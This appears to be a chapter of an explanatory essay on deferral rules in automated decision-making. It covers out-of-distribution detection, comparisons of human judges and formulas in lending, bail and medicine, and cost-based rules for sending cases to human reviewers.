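The model's own confidence, usually the probability it gives to the more likely outcome, is a poor substitute for these checks because it comes from the same formula the lender is worried about. Joan's 12% risk of default, for example, is an 88% confidence that she will repay. The confidence of a linear formula also tends to rise as inputs move further from the data it was fitted to. If a clerk types Joan's debt ratio as 450, her log-odds of default become −3.4 + 18 − 0.4 = 14.2, and the formula gives 99.9999% confidence that she will default. For a borrower with no debts and a credit score of 850, it gives only 99.7% confidence of repayment.

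Neural networks can also become highly confident far from their training data. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, proved this for a very common kind, built from units that turn negative inputs into zero and leave positive ones unchanged. Such a network divides all possible inputs into a finite number of regions and acts as a linear formula inside each. A straight line away from the data eventually enters a region that goes on forever. From there, in almost every direction, the score for one outcome keeps rising relative to the others, and the confidence approaches 100%. Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, found that, under mild conditions, the uncertainty measured by ensembles and several other methods levels off as a single feature becomes more extreme, when it should keep rising.

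Designers can prevent a network from becoming arbitrarily confident on inputs far from its training data. Hein and colleagues showed that an older type of network, based on distances to stored examples, gives every class nearly the same probability on such inputs. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proves that adding one extra class to an ordinary network also prevents arbitrarily high confidence.

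A model's confidence indicates how uncertain the outcome is, not whether the person belongs to the validated population. A borrower with a 50% risk of default may closely resemble thousands of past borrowers in the data, half of whom defaulted. Whether he will repay is uncertain, but he clearly belongs to the population.

### Tests on patients' records

Most of the direct evidence from people's records comes from intensive care. Researchers leave a group of patients out of the training data, then test whether a detector gives that group higher scores than it gives ordinary patients.

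*Trust Issues* (Ulmer, Meijerink and Cinà, 2020) tested whether detectors could flag patients unlike those a model was trained on. The models used a patient's first 48 hours of measurements to predict death in hospital. With advice from medical professionals, the researchers left groups such as newborns, emergency admissions and people with epilepsy out of the training data. In the records of a Boston hospital, the detectors picked out only the newborns. They did little better than guessing on emergency admissions, even though the models predicted death less accurately for that group, with an AUC between 0.71 and 0.74, compared with about 0.85 for patients in general. A hospital that had trained its model on planned admissions would have got worse predictions for emergency patients, with no reliable warning.

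The opposite happened when Ulmer and colleagues took the out-of-population patients from a second database, covering hospitals across the United States. The two sets of patients barely overlapped when plotted, and simple density models were best at separating them. Yet models trained on one database predicted deaths well in the other. A detector that flagged every patient from the second database would have been right about where they came from, but deferring them all to human review would have discarded good predictions.

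Zadorozhny and colleagues were more successful. They advise basing tests on a system's own inclusion and exclusion criteria, which is sensible because those criteria define whom the system is for. Their example was an Amsterdam model for patients about to leave intensive care. A normalizing flow distinguished patients on their last day almost perfectly from those with four or five days left, and its AUC for detecting COVID-19 patients was above 0.9. It also gave higher scores to patients on ventilators, although no field recorded ventilation, because their other measurements reflected it. These groups were probably easier to detect because serious illness changes many measurements at once.

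*Unmasking the Chameleons* (Azizmalayeri, Abu-Hanna and Ciná, 2023), the largest of these studies, compared 24 detectors on two intensive-care databases. When the outsiders came from the other database, the best detectors had AUCs of 0.998 and 1.00. When the training data covered only patients over 70 and the outsiders were younger, the best AUCs were 0.57 on one database and 0.52 on the other. One network's confidence, used as a detector, had an AUC of 0.13 on patients from the other database, meaning the network was usually *more* confident about them than about patients from its own database. *A Benchmark of Medical Out of Distribution Detection* (Cao, Huang and colleagues, 2020) had found a similar pattern in medical images, where detectors missed cases close to the training data.

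Some of those misses may be harmless. A patient of 69 has much the same blood pressure as one of 71, and a model that works for one will often work for the other, though the emergency admissions show that it doesn't always.

### Newer results

Recent work has done more to explain these failures than to fix them. Li and colleagues argue that a model trained to tell cats from dogs need not learn what distinguishes either from an aeroplane, so its internal features may not contain the information a detector needs. Training on examples of outsiders helps only if later outsiders are similar. They trained a network to recognize keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "something else". The network then flagged bottles and cans as outsiders but missed hamsters and mice. Similarly, if a lender trained a detector with self-employed roofers as the example outsiders, it might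 flag self-employed plumbers but miss people living on investments.

In *CCD*, Wu, Hao and colleagues (2026) studied *tabular foundation models*, which make predictions from a table of labelled examples without retraining. They wanted detectors to accept new people and reject only rows from categories missing from the examples. With one fixed set of examples, 13 of 14 detectors rated ordinary rows as more unusual just because they came from a new source, such as a new person, course or period. On a table of hand gestures, a model's typical confidence was 0.98 for known gestures by familiar people, 0.76 for gestures missing from its examples, and 0.51 for known gestures by new people.

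Many evaluations split the rows at random, which hides this problem because the same people appear in both the training and the test data. On six tables, this raised the AUC of all eight detectors tested by 5 to 16 points. The Amsterdam data contain 58,142 daily records from only 15,753 patients, so a random split could easily put the same patient in both sets. Joan's lender has one row per borrower, which avoids this mistake, but if it opened a new branch, all the applicants there would come from a new source.

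Wu and colleagues' remedy is to leave out one group of people at a time and score them against the rest. The scores show how unusual an ordinary newcomer looks, and the detector then looks for people who are more unusual than that. Combined with a weighted mix of distances and confidence, the method reached an average AUC of 0.82 on 14 tables, compared with 0.74 for nearest neighbours. A lender could adapt the idea by leaving out one branch at a time, but the result doesn't carry over directly, because the outsiders in these tests belonged to a new category, whereas loans have the same two outcomes, repayment or default, for every borrower.

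Better tests for outlier detection are coming. *MacrOData* (Ding, Klüttermann et al., 2026) presents 2,446 collected or generated datasets for detecting outliers in tables, compared with 57 in the usual benchmark.

There is much less evidence for language models that assess people. The closest result in Li and colleagues is for a language model that classifies how two sentences are related. With a threshold that accepted 95% of familiar examples, confidence-based detectors missed more than nine in ten examples from two other datasets. That is discouraging, but the task is very different from judging a job application. Free text also has no columns for a range check, and an employer that buys access to a language model usually can't inspect its training data. The employer can still compare each new application with the ones it used to test the system, which is closer to what it needs to know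 than a comparison with the training data.

### What a pile of flagged cases contains

Even a good detector produces mostly false alarms when outsiders are rare. Suppose 100 of 10,000 applicants are outside the validated population. A detector catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 5% of everyone else:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside the population | 80 | 20 | 100 |
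| Inside the population | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 575 | 9,425 | 10,000 |

Only 14% of the flagged applicants are outside the validated population, and 20 unflagged outsiders get an automatic decision that nobody has shown to be reliable for them. The flags are still informative, since the 575 flagged applicants include about 80 outsiders, while 575 picked at random would include about six. But a loan officer who opens seven flagged files and finds one outsider may stop taking the flags seriously. Whether the search is worthwhile depends on how burdensome it is to defer a case.

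This detector is also better than most of those in the studies above. If the scores of insiders and outsiders followed bell curves of equal width, its AUC would be 0.96. A detector with an AUC of 0.82, the average that Wu and colleagues reached, would catch only about 36 of the 100 at the same 5% false alarm rate.

The same detector's flags are right much more often after a large change in the applicant population. If the lender began advertising to tradespeople and 1,000 of the 10,000 applicants were outsiders, the detector would flag 800 of them along with 450 other applicants, and 64% of the flags would be right. A sudden rise in flags is therefore worth investigating even if most single flags aren't.

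### Changes that don't show in anyone's features

All these methods compare features with features. Whether that can work depends on what has changed since the lender collected its data:

| Kind of shift | What changes | Example | Can a check on features find it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | The mix of people | Self-employed people start applying | Yes, if the relevant features are on file |
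| Label shift | How common the outcome is | Twice as many applicants will default, but they look like earlier defaulters | Only faintly, across many applicants |
| Concept shift | The risk for people with the same features | A recession makes heavy debts more dangerous | No |
| Semantic shift | The categories themselves | Patients arrive with a disease that a diagnostic system can't name | Sometimes |

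The lender's branch in a richer region is an example of concept shift. A detector would not flag applicants there who matched earlier borrowers exactly, even though the formula overstates their risk. Only outcomes can reveal this error, and the lender's take three years, so it would help to track an earlier measure too, such as payments missed in the first six months.

A population often changes in more than one way at once. A recession alters both who applies and how risky they are, and a detector may pick up the change in applicants when the change in risk is causing the prediction errors.

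### What the theory rules out

Even a better detector may miss some outsiders whose features are on file. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?* (2022), Fang, Li and colleagues proved that no method that learns only from insiders is guaranteed to approach the best possible detector for every kind of outsider as its data grow. One obstacle is that insiders and outsiders can have the same features.

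Suppose a lender has 10,000 applicants, and some combination of features occurs in 10% of insiders and 50% of outsiders. If 100 of the applicants are outsiders, 990 insiders and 50 outsiders have these features, and the lender makes fewer mistakes by treating them all as insiders. If half the applicants are outsiders, 500 insiders and 2,500 outsiders have them, and the lender should flag them all as outsiders. The training files contain only insiders and are identical in both situations, so no method can learn from them which rule to use. *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li et al., 2024) proves similar results for methods that only rank people, as the AUC requires.

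Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) showed in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* that detection can remain impossible even when no one inside the validated population has the same features as anyone outside it. There are always gaps between the people on file, and a new person who falls in one could belong to either group.

Their other results are more encouraging. If every outsider is at least some known distance from every possible insider, the lender can accept anyone closer than that to an earlier borrower and flag everyone else. It will never accept an outsider, and with enough earlier borrowers' files it will accept nearly all insiders. This is essentially a nearest-neighbour check, and the result may explain why detectors do so well on patients from a different database. Detection is also possible without this gap if the groups don't overlap and the density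 of either one changes smoothly.

People rarely fall into such clearly separated groups. No gap separates patients of 69 from patients of 71, or salaried workers from people who are salaried in name only. The 2022 paper concludes that "we should not expect a universally working algorithm". A lender therefore has reason to decide which people outside the validated population matter most and test for those, as Zadorozhny and colleagues recommend.

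### Who has to speak up

None of these methods can flag Paul, because his settlement, like the moviegoer's broken leg, isn't on file. The ventilated patients in Amsterdam show that a detector can sometimes find an unrecorded fact through its effects on other fields, but Paul's settlement is due next month and hasn't affected any other fields yet.

Applicants like Paul need a way to identify themselves. The lender could provide one by asking an open question on the form, such as whether anything about their finances is about to change, or by inviting them in the refusal letter to send new evidence, provided it reaches someone who can act on it. The commission salesman also needs a way to identify himself, because the lender's categories hide what makes him unusual, but he can point this out only if the lender tells applicants whom the formula is for. Joan shouldn't have to do anything, because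 the lender can find her with a one-line rule. Applicants can't be expected to report concept shift, since they can't tell from their own circumstances that the link between debt and default has changed.

Self-identification works only for facts that help the applicant. Paul has every reason to mention his settlement, but an applicant who has just heard that her employer is closing has a strong reason to keep quiet. To learn about unfavorable facts, the lender has to ask every applicant a specific question and check some of the answers.

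## Whether people judge unusual cases better than a formula does

A lender that notices Joan's case is unusual and passes her file to a loan officer helps her only if the officer decides better than the formula would. Researchers have compared people with formulas for about a century, and on average the formulas have done better. But most of these comparisons involve fairly ordinary cases, while a lender defers a case because something about it is unusual.

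### Meehl's comparison and the studies since

Meehl set out the problem in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* describes the two methods. In the clinical method, a person thinks the information over informally, sometimes with colleagues. In the mechanical method, a fixed procedure such as an equation turns the same information into a prediction.

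The earliest study Meehl found was about parole. In the 1920s the sociologist Ernest Burgess picked 21 facts about prisoners, such as whether a man had held a job, and gave one point for each favourable fact. Anyone with at least ten points counted as likely to succeed on parole. Recht (2025), in *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making*, reports how this compared with the predictions of two prison psychiatrists for 1,000 men in Illinois:

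| | Correct when predicting success | Correct when predicting a violation |
|---|---|---|
| First psychiatrist | 85% | 30% |
| Second psychiatrist | 80% | 51% |
| Burgess's points | 86% | 51% |

The psychiatrists could also answer "uncertain", which let them skip difficult men. Burgess's points gave a prediction for everyone and still did at least as well as either psychiatrist on both measures.

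Meehl counted between 16 and 20 relevant studies. According to *Notes on Meehl 1954 Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*, the statistical method was about as good or better in all but one. Much larger reviews followed. In 2000, Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, analysed 136 studies of health and behaviour and found mechanical predictions about 10% more accurate on average. The mechanical method was clearly better in 46% of the studies and the clinicians in only 6%. The other 48% were ties, which Grove and colleagues defined as a gap of less than about nine or ten percentage points. (Recht gives the margin as about five.)

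Stefanía Ægisdóttir and colleagues reached a similar result in 2006. In their strictest set of 48 comparisons, statistical methods did better in 52%, clinicians did better in 10%, and the two did about equally well in 38%. Overall, the statistical methods were about 13% more accurate.

### How the scoring favours the formula

Recht argues that formulas win largely because of how researchers compare them with human judges. Researchers score both on average performance and require both to use the same recorded facts. Under those rules, two people with identical files should get identical predictions, and the best prediction is determined by how often the outcome occurs among people with that file.

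Suppose that 12 of 100 borrowers with Paul's figures default. If the researchers use the Brier score, the best single prediction for all 100 is 12%, which gives an average squared error of 0.1056. A prediction of 5% would give 0.1105, and 20% would give 0.1120. Other scoring rules can have other best predictions, but once the researchers choose a rule, the best prediction depends only on the group's default rate. Recht calls this *metrical determinism*, because the measure fixes the best procedure in advance.

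Suppose a loan officer can see more than the file. Two of the 100 have a signed settlement like Paul's, and both will repay. She finds out, predicts a 0% chance of default for them and leaves everyone else at 12%. Her average error falls only from 0.1056 to 0.1053, even though she was exactly right about two people whom the formula would have refused. If she also believes a good story from one man who later defaults, and gives him 0% too, her error rises to 0.1076, which is worse than the formula's.

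Meehl would probably have accepted that verdict. He allowed that clinicians can notice things no table contains, like the broken leg. But his answer to a clinician who insists that a case is special was "Why should we care whether you think this one is different". Somebody should first count how often the clinician is right when he calls a case special.

Recht goes too far in calling the contest rigged. The argument shows that the ideal prediction is a statistic, but Burgess's unweighted count of 21 facts was not the ideal one. The rules allowed the psychiatrists to do better than that count, and their failure to do so is evidence about how well people combine facts.

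Recht's argument is stronger on when the comparison between clinicians and formulas applies. Both must have the same data and choose from a short list of outcomes, and future cases must resemble past ones. Joan's case may not meet the last condition. Recht notes that if new people's outcomes are completely unlike past experience, neither the formula nor the clinician can predict them well.

### The outcomes nobody sees

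Decisions are harder to compare than predictions because a decision can determine whether anyone sees the outcome. Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem. A court learns how defendants behave only if it releases them. Similarly, banks see repayment only from people they lent to, and employers see job performance only from people they hired.

Suppose a bail algorithm would release 100 low-risk defendants. The judge releases 80 of them, and eight miss court or get arrested again. To evaluate the algorithm, a researcher has to know what the other 20 would have done, but the court's records don't show that or the judge's reasons for detaining them. If she chose them for no good reason, perhaps two would have missed court or been arrested again, and the algorithm's failure rate would be 10%. If she detained them because she knew of threats to witnesses, perhaps ten would have, and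 the rate would be 18%.

One response is to calculate the best and worst cases, as Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) did in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* for the bail judges of a large city in the eastern United States. Depending on what they assumed about the detained defendants, from 0% to 98% of the judges could have done worse than the algorithm.

Their main method uses the court's rota. Judges took the cases that came up on their shifts, so within a given shift and period, which judge a defendant got was more or less random. Some judges released just over 70% of defendants and others more than 95%, so very few outcomes are missing for the most lenient judges. The researchers plotted each judge's misconduct rate, meaning the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again, against the judge's release rate. They then drew a line through the points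 and extended it to a release rate of 100%, which gave an estimated misconduct rate of 14.7% if the court had released everyone.

Repeating the exercise for defendants below each risk score shows how the algorithm would have performed at different release rates. The researchers could then compare each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. In this comparison, a judge does badly only if she releases the wrong people, not because she is stricter than the algorithm's designers.

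### Judges who overrule a bail algorithm

Algorithms had already done well against judges working alone. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* cites a study in which Jon Kleinberg and colleagues estimated that an algorithm could reduce crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or reduce jailing by up to 41.9% without increasing crime. Angelova and colleagues asked whether a judge who can reject an algorithm's recommendation does better than the algorithm alone.

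Angelova and colleagues studied 37,855 cases and 62 judges between October 2016 and March 2020. The judges rejected 12% of the recommendations to release a defendant and 54% of the recommendations to detain one. The researchers estimate that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm would have done at the same release rate. On average, the judges' choices raised defendant misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. For an estimated 69% of judges, releasing the same number of people at random would have led to less misconduct.

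The comparison with random release is startling, but it is one of the less certain results, with a standard error of 14 points. The finding about releasing everybody is similarly uncertain. The estimated misconduct rate if the court had released everybody is 14.7%, compared with 15.9% among the people the judges chose to release, which would mean the judges detained people who were safer on average than the ones they let go. But the 14.7% could easily be off by two points, which is more than the 1.2-point gap between the rates.

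The 90% figure is more robust. It was at least 87% when the researchers extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge's release rate and assumed the best or worst about the remaining defendants. It was 91% when they weighted each kind of misconduct by its cost to society. The judges also can't easily justify their decisions by citing other aims, because the law there lets them consider only the risk of misconduct at this stage.

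The remaining 10%, or about six judges, did better than the algorithm. Luck probably doesn't explain the differences between judges, since how well each judge did in the first half of their cases predicted fairly well how they did in the second half (a correlation of 0.64 after allowing for statistical noise).

The researchers split the judges into two groups to learn what the better ones did differently. (The better group included anyone with more than about a one in ten chance of outperforming the algorithm, so it probably contains some judges who didn't.) Both groups overrode the algorithm about equally often and used the recorded facts in much the same way, but they differed in how they used facts the algorithm ignores. The researchers built models that predicted the judges' decisions from the recorded facts alone. The better judges outperformed the model of their own decisions, so the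 other things they considered were useful. The weaker judges did worse than theirs, so a computer imitating them would have made better decisions.

The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address. They also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release. In a survey, they put far more weight on demographic factors such as race, while the better judges put more on mental health, substance abuse and money. Years of experience made no detectable difference. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely than other judges to be in the better group.

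The results are weaker evidence about people like Paul and Joan. These judges generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes, and they typically asked the defendant no questions. Most of the facts they considered beyond the score, such as homelessness or an officer's note about threats, were already in that report. A judge who could question Paul might do better. The city had also tested its algorithm on its own defendants and updated it several times, so the judges were compared with it on the population for which it was most likely to be accurate.

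Angelova and colleagues cite similar results from other fields. Hiring managers who often overrode a recommendation made worse hires, and most exceptions doctors made to guidelines for an irregular heartbeat had no measurable justification. Radiologists who received an algorithm's predictions did not make more correct decisions on average unless they also had contextual information.

### Child-welfare screeners with faulty scores

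Human reviewers did much better in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where some of the scores were wrong and the staff had other information to compare them with. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) studied the county's child-welfare hotline, whose workers decide which calls to investigate. From August 2016, a tool scored most calls from 1 to 20, using government records to predict whether a child would later be removed from home or become the subject of another call. If the predicted risk of removal was high enough, the tool marked the investigation as mandatory, and workers needed a supervisor's approval to skip it.

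A software fault sometimes fed the model zeros instead of the family's real history, so the workers saw wrong scores. The researchers later recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions. Their data cover 11,802 calls from before and after the tool was introduced.

Among families with a displayed score between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of those whose score should have been higher, compared with about 30% of the others. In cases where an investigation should have been mandatory, workers were as likely to investigate when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low as when it was correct. These workers clearly weren't just following the displayed scores, as people with automation bias do.

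They were less good at spotting scores that were too high. Except at the top of the scale, they investigated families with inflated scores about as often as families with correct ones. They investigated 66% of the families the tool marked as mandatory, and 57% of those it marked by mistake.

The workers' decisions agreed with the score the formula would have produced from the right data, but the formula itself can be wrong about a family. Social workers' later decisions provide some independent support. Among families with displayed scores in the same band, they opened cases for more than half of the underrated families they visited and only 15% of the others. But they didn't visit families whose calls the hotline had screened out, so the selective labels problem applies here too.

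Conditions also made the errors easier to catch. The workers had heard the call, could look up the correct records in another system, and had learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and colleagues ask whether people hired later would do as well. The errors were sometimes large and affected some families much more than others. The Dutch probation officers who missed their swapped formulas had a harder task, because that mistake typically changed a score by only a few points.

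### What the Harris County magistrates knew

A separate question is how often decision-makers act on facts that aren't in the data. *Do Judges Behave Like Algorithms?* provides some evidence from bail hearings for the more serious misdemeanours in Harris County, Texas, which includes Houston. The study covers 22,361 cases and 21 magistrates, and tests whether a short series of yes-or-no questions about the court record can reproduce each magistrate's decisions on whether to release someone without cash bail.

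Many such series usually fit about equally well, so the researchers collected all the good ones for each magistrate. In about 18% of cases, none of them matched the magistrate's decision. The researchers read the paperwork for 100 of these cases and found an explanation for every one. Some were errors on the form. In others, the magistrate knew about events outside the county. One defendant, for example, said he had missed court because he was in custody somewhere else, which is similar to the broken-leg example. Sometimes the record left out important details. Two defendants faced the same category of family assault charge, for example, but one attack was far more violent.

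The study treats all these cases as noise and removes them before modelling the rest. Simple rules then match at least 85% of the decisions of 17 of the 21 magistrates. That is less impressive than it sounds, because the cases that didn't fit had already gone. Magistrates had also refused release without cash bail in 82.5% of the original cases, so a rule that always predicted refusal would have been right most of the time. (The better models weren't doing that, since they also predicted many of the approvals.)

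The discarded 18% are the most interesting part for someone deciding whether to defer a case, because they show that magistrates act on facts missing from the data. The study models the magistrates' decisions and has no data on what the defendants did next, so it can't establish whether the magistrates were right to act on those facts.

The magistrates also disagreed with one another. A single magistrate decided two similar cases the same way about 76% of the time, but two different magistrates did so only about 55% of the time. Missing facts can't easily explain the gap, since they would affect both comparisons. When a human decides an unusual defendant's case, the outcome therefore depends partly on the habits of whichever magistrate is on duty.

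### Doctors and difficult diagnoses

Doctors do better against formulas than bail judges do. *Clinical judgment shows similar and sometimes superior discrimination* (Colunga-Lozano, Foroutan and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 41 studies in which doctors and statistical models predicted how patients would fare. The median AUC was 0.73 for the models and 0.71 for the doctors. Of 124 direct comparisons, 31 favoured the models, 35 favoured the doctors and 58 showed no significant difference.

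The models were better calibrated in all four studies that compared calibration, which matters to a hospital that treats everyone above a set level of risk. But the evidence is weak because 39 of the 41 studies had a high risk of bias.

Newer AI systems can also collect information themselves. *Building Medical Superintelligence* (Microsoft AI, October 2026) describes a study, published in *Science* that month, in which the company's system MAI-DxO and generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians who had reference materials. On more typical emergency cases, the figures were 80% and 47%.

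This weakens one of the usual arguments for human review. Meehl's formula had no input for the broken leg, so a person had to notice it. A system that asks questions might uncover such a fact itself. The physicians were also further behind on the very hard cases than on the typical ones, so people don't necessarily do better when a case is unusual.

But a hard case may still be well represented in a system's training data. Doctors may have written a great deal about a rare disease, while a common infection may look different in a kind of patient whom the data hardly include. The results are grouped by the difficulty of the case, not by how closely the patients resembled the training data, so they can't show how accurate the system is for patients unlike those in its data or whether it would recognize such a patient. A real patient may also mention something that nobody thought to include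 in a simulation. And a hospital would normally send its hardest cases to specialists, who might do better than generalists.

### When a reviewer is likely to add something

A reviewer has the best chance of improving on a formula when she can learn a relevant fact that the formula doesn't have. The hotline workers in Allegheny County, for example, had the call and the correct records. If Paul's lender sends his unchanged file to an officer who can't contact him, she has only the facts the formula already used, and the long record of comparisons suggests she will probably do no better. Extra facts don't guarantee an improvement, since most of the bail judges had some and used them badly.

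Reviewers also need to learn whether their exceptions were justified, and selective labels make this hard for them as well as for researchers. A bail judge may hear when someone she released gets into trouble, but she can't learn whether someone she detained would have behaved. This may be one reason experience didn't help. A loan officer who approves people the formula would have refused does see the results, but only after three years and in small numbers. If she approves 50 people with a predicted risk of 12%, about six should default. Three defaults would be encouraging, but even if her choices were no better than random, she would see three or fewer about 13% of the time.

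Joan's case depends more on the reviewer's expertise. Angelova and colleagues' results come from a population on which the city had tested its algorithm, so they are a poor guide to Joan's case, where the lender's formula is based on almost no relevant evidence. The loan officer may not have much evidence either. If she has spent years reading the accounts of small building firms and has seen which owners repaid, she has relevant experience that isn't reflected in the formula. But if nearly all her borrowers have also been salaried, the lender should find someone else to review Joan's application.

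## Setting the rule for when to defer

Sending Joan's file to the right loan officer costs the lender money and makes Joan wait, and the officer may still get it wrong. Setting a deferral rule means weighing these drawbacks against the risk of letting the formula decide.

### Chow's rule

Suppose a wrong decision costs 1, whoever makes it, and a right one costs nothing. If the system has a chance *e* of being wrong about someone, letting it decide costs *e* on average. If a review costs *c* in staff time and the reviewer has a chance *r* of being wrong, deferring costs *c* + *r*. The system should therefore defer when:

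e > c + r

If a review counts as 0.05 of an error and reviewers are wrong 15% of the time, the system decides the cases where its own chance of error is below 20% and sends the rest to reviewers.

C. K. Chow developed the idea for machines that read printed characters, and *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering* (2026) credits his 1970 paper with the optimal rule. For a yes-or-no outcome, if deferring is one-fifth as bad as a wrong decision, the system decides only when the probability of "yes" is above 80% or below 20%. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that the decision is the same at 88% as at 96%, so the estimates need to be accurate only near the two limits. If deferring is at least half as bad as a wrong decision, the system never defers, because picking the likelier of two outcomes is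 wrong at most half the time.

*Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) states the rule with a cost of deferring that can also vary from case to case. If reviewers are wrong about unusual people 30% of the time, the threshold for those people rises to 0.35. At a 25% chance of error, the system would then send an ordinary person's case to a reviewer but decide an unusual person's case itself. This is correct, though counterintuitive, if the error rates are accurate, because the reviewer would be wrong about the unusual person more often than the system would.

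Joan's lender has to adapt the rule because its two kinds of mistake have different costs. If the profit on a good loan is counted as 1, a bad loan costs 9. At a default risk of *p*, approving costs 9*p* on average and refusing costs 1 − *p*, and the formula gives the cheaper option. If a review costs 0.3 in staff time and the officers' mistakes cost another 0.4 on average, deferring is worthwhile only when both 9*p* and 1 − *p* are above 0.7, which means a risk between about 8% and 30%. The lender automatically approves people below that band and refuses people above it.

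### Checking validity first

All of this assumes that the system estimates its own error correctly. Suppose it gives a self-employed applicant a predicted risk of 3%, but self-employed people with her figures actually have five times the predicted odds of default, which makes her risk about 13%. The lender approves her automatically, at an expected cost of 1.2, when a review would have cost 0.7. No sensible threshold would have sent her to review, because her predicted risk was so low.

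Researchers have long known about this weakness. *The Data Replication Method for the Classification with Reject Option* (2010) reports earlier findings that Chow's rule performs badly when the probability estimates contain significant errors. *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* (2020) found that a rule based on confidence worked poorly because the model was overconfident about unfamiliar questions. According to *WILDS* (2020), it is also difficult to keep deferrals at a chosen rate when the population changes. *Know When to Abstain* (2025) says that few studies had looked at such changes, and that those had mostly concerned new categories of outcome rather than new kinds of people.

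The lender therefore has to check whether the estimate applies to an applicant before considering its size. If a range check or a distance measure shows that the applicant is outside the validated population, the lender has no reliable *e* to compare with the cost of a review. The 30% error rate for reviewers is also uncertain, because it comes from few cases. But a reviewer, unlike the formula, can ask for tax returns. The lender could also have officers decide a batch of such applications and track the outcomes, which would eventually give it a reliable estimate of *r*.

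### Error and coverage

Computer scientists call it *selective prediction* when a system decides only the cases it is confident about, and *coverage* is the share of cases it decides. They usually judge such a system by plotting its error rate against its coverage, a framework that *Explicit Abstention Knobs* traces to Ran El-Yaniv and Yair Wiener in 2010. (Conformal prediction gives a similar rule if the lender defers everyone whose range includes both repayment and default.)

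Suppose a system is wrong about 4% of its 500 easiest cases, 10% of the next 300 and 30% of the hardest 200. Reviewers are wrong 15% of the time, and each review costs 0.05:

| Coverage | System's errors | System's error rate | Reviewers' errors | All errors | Total cost with reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 110 | 11% | 0 | 110 | 110 |
| 80% | 50 | 6.25% | 30 | 80 | 90 |
| 50% | 20 | 4% | 75 | 95 | 120 |

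The system's own error rate keeps improving as coverage falls, but the total cost is lowest at 80% coverage, the level set by Chow's threshold of 0.20. If reviewers were wrong about 30% of the hardest 200 cases, they would make as many mistakes there as the system, and the lender would do better not to defer at all. A vendor who advertises only the 4% leaves out most of the mistakes. *FairlyUncertain* (2024) describes an extreme version of this problem, in which a model that may decline almost every case can easily get a perfect record on the few it decides.

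### Learning where a reviewer does better

A single figure for *r* hides how much a reviewer's accuracy varies between groups. One officer may be wrong about 5% of shopkeepers and 40% of commission salesmen. In 2018 David Madras and colleagues proposed *learning to defer*, which trains a system on a reviewer's past decisions so that it can predict which cases that reviewer will judge better than it would. Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag gave the method a firmer mathematical basis in 2020.

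Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, describe how the 2020 version works. The system has one output for each possible outcome and an extra output for "defer", and the outputs are shares that add up to 1. For each past case, training tries to reduce this quantity:

loss = −log(share for the true outcome) − [1 if the reviewer was right, otherwise 0] × log(share for "defer")

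The system is always rewarded for giving a larger share to the true outcome, but it is rewarded for giving a larger share to "defer" only when the reviewer was right. Suppose one type of applicant has a 70% chance of repaying, and the reviewer is right about that type 85% of the time. The best shares are then proportional to 0.70 for repayment, 0.30 for default and 0.85 for deferral, or about 38%, 16% and 46%. Deferral has the largest share, so the system defers. In general, it defers whenever the reviewer is at least as likely to be right as the system.

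Learning a rule for when to defer requires records of what the reviewer decided and what happened next, but a lender has no repayment records for the people it refused. It also assumes that the reviewer will keep behaving the same way. Even a recent paper, *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026), lists missing records, changes in reviewers' behaviour and limits on their availability as outside its analysis.

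### Busy and changing reviewers

*Learning to Assign Prediction Tasks to Agents with Capacity Constraints* (Wu, Kher and Smyth, 2026) studies reviewers who can take only a fixed share of cases. The best rule subtracts a penalty, called a "shadow price", from each reviewer's expected accuracy. The penalty rises when more cases would otherwise go to that reviewer than she can take. Suppose an officer has time to review only one of two files. On the first, the system has a 40% chance of error and she has a 38% chance. On the second, the system has a 25% chance and she has a 5% chance. She should get the second file, because she lowers the chance of error by 20 points there and by only 2 on the first, even though the system is less sure about the first.

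The right threshold also depends on the queue. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) models a system in which a language model answers questions or passes them to experts. Each deferral makes later cases wait, so the system should add the expected cost of that delay to the cost of the review. If the backlog adds 0.10, a threshold of 0.20 becomes 0.30. This is efficient, but whether a borderline applicant gets a human decision then depends on how many other people applied that week.

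The system designed by Saketos and colleagues gets feedback on its answer only when it defers the question to an expert. If a few early reviews make it look more accurate than it is, it may stop deferring that kind of question and never get the feedback needed to correct the mistake. The system therefore uses the lowest accuracy consistent with the evidence, which makes it defer more at first. Saketos and colleagues also assume that the experts are always right, an assumption no lender could make.

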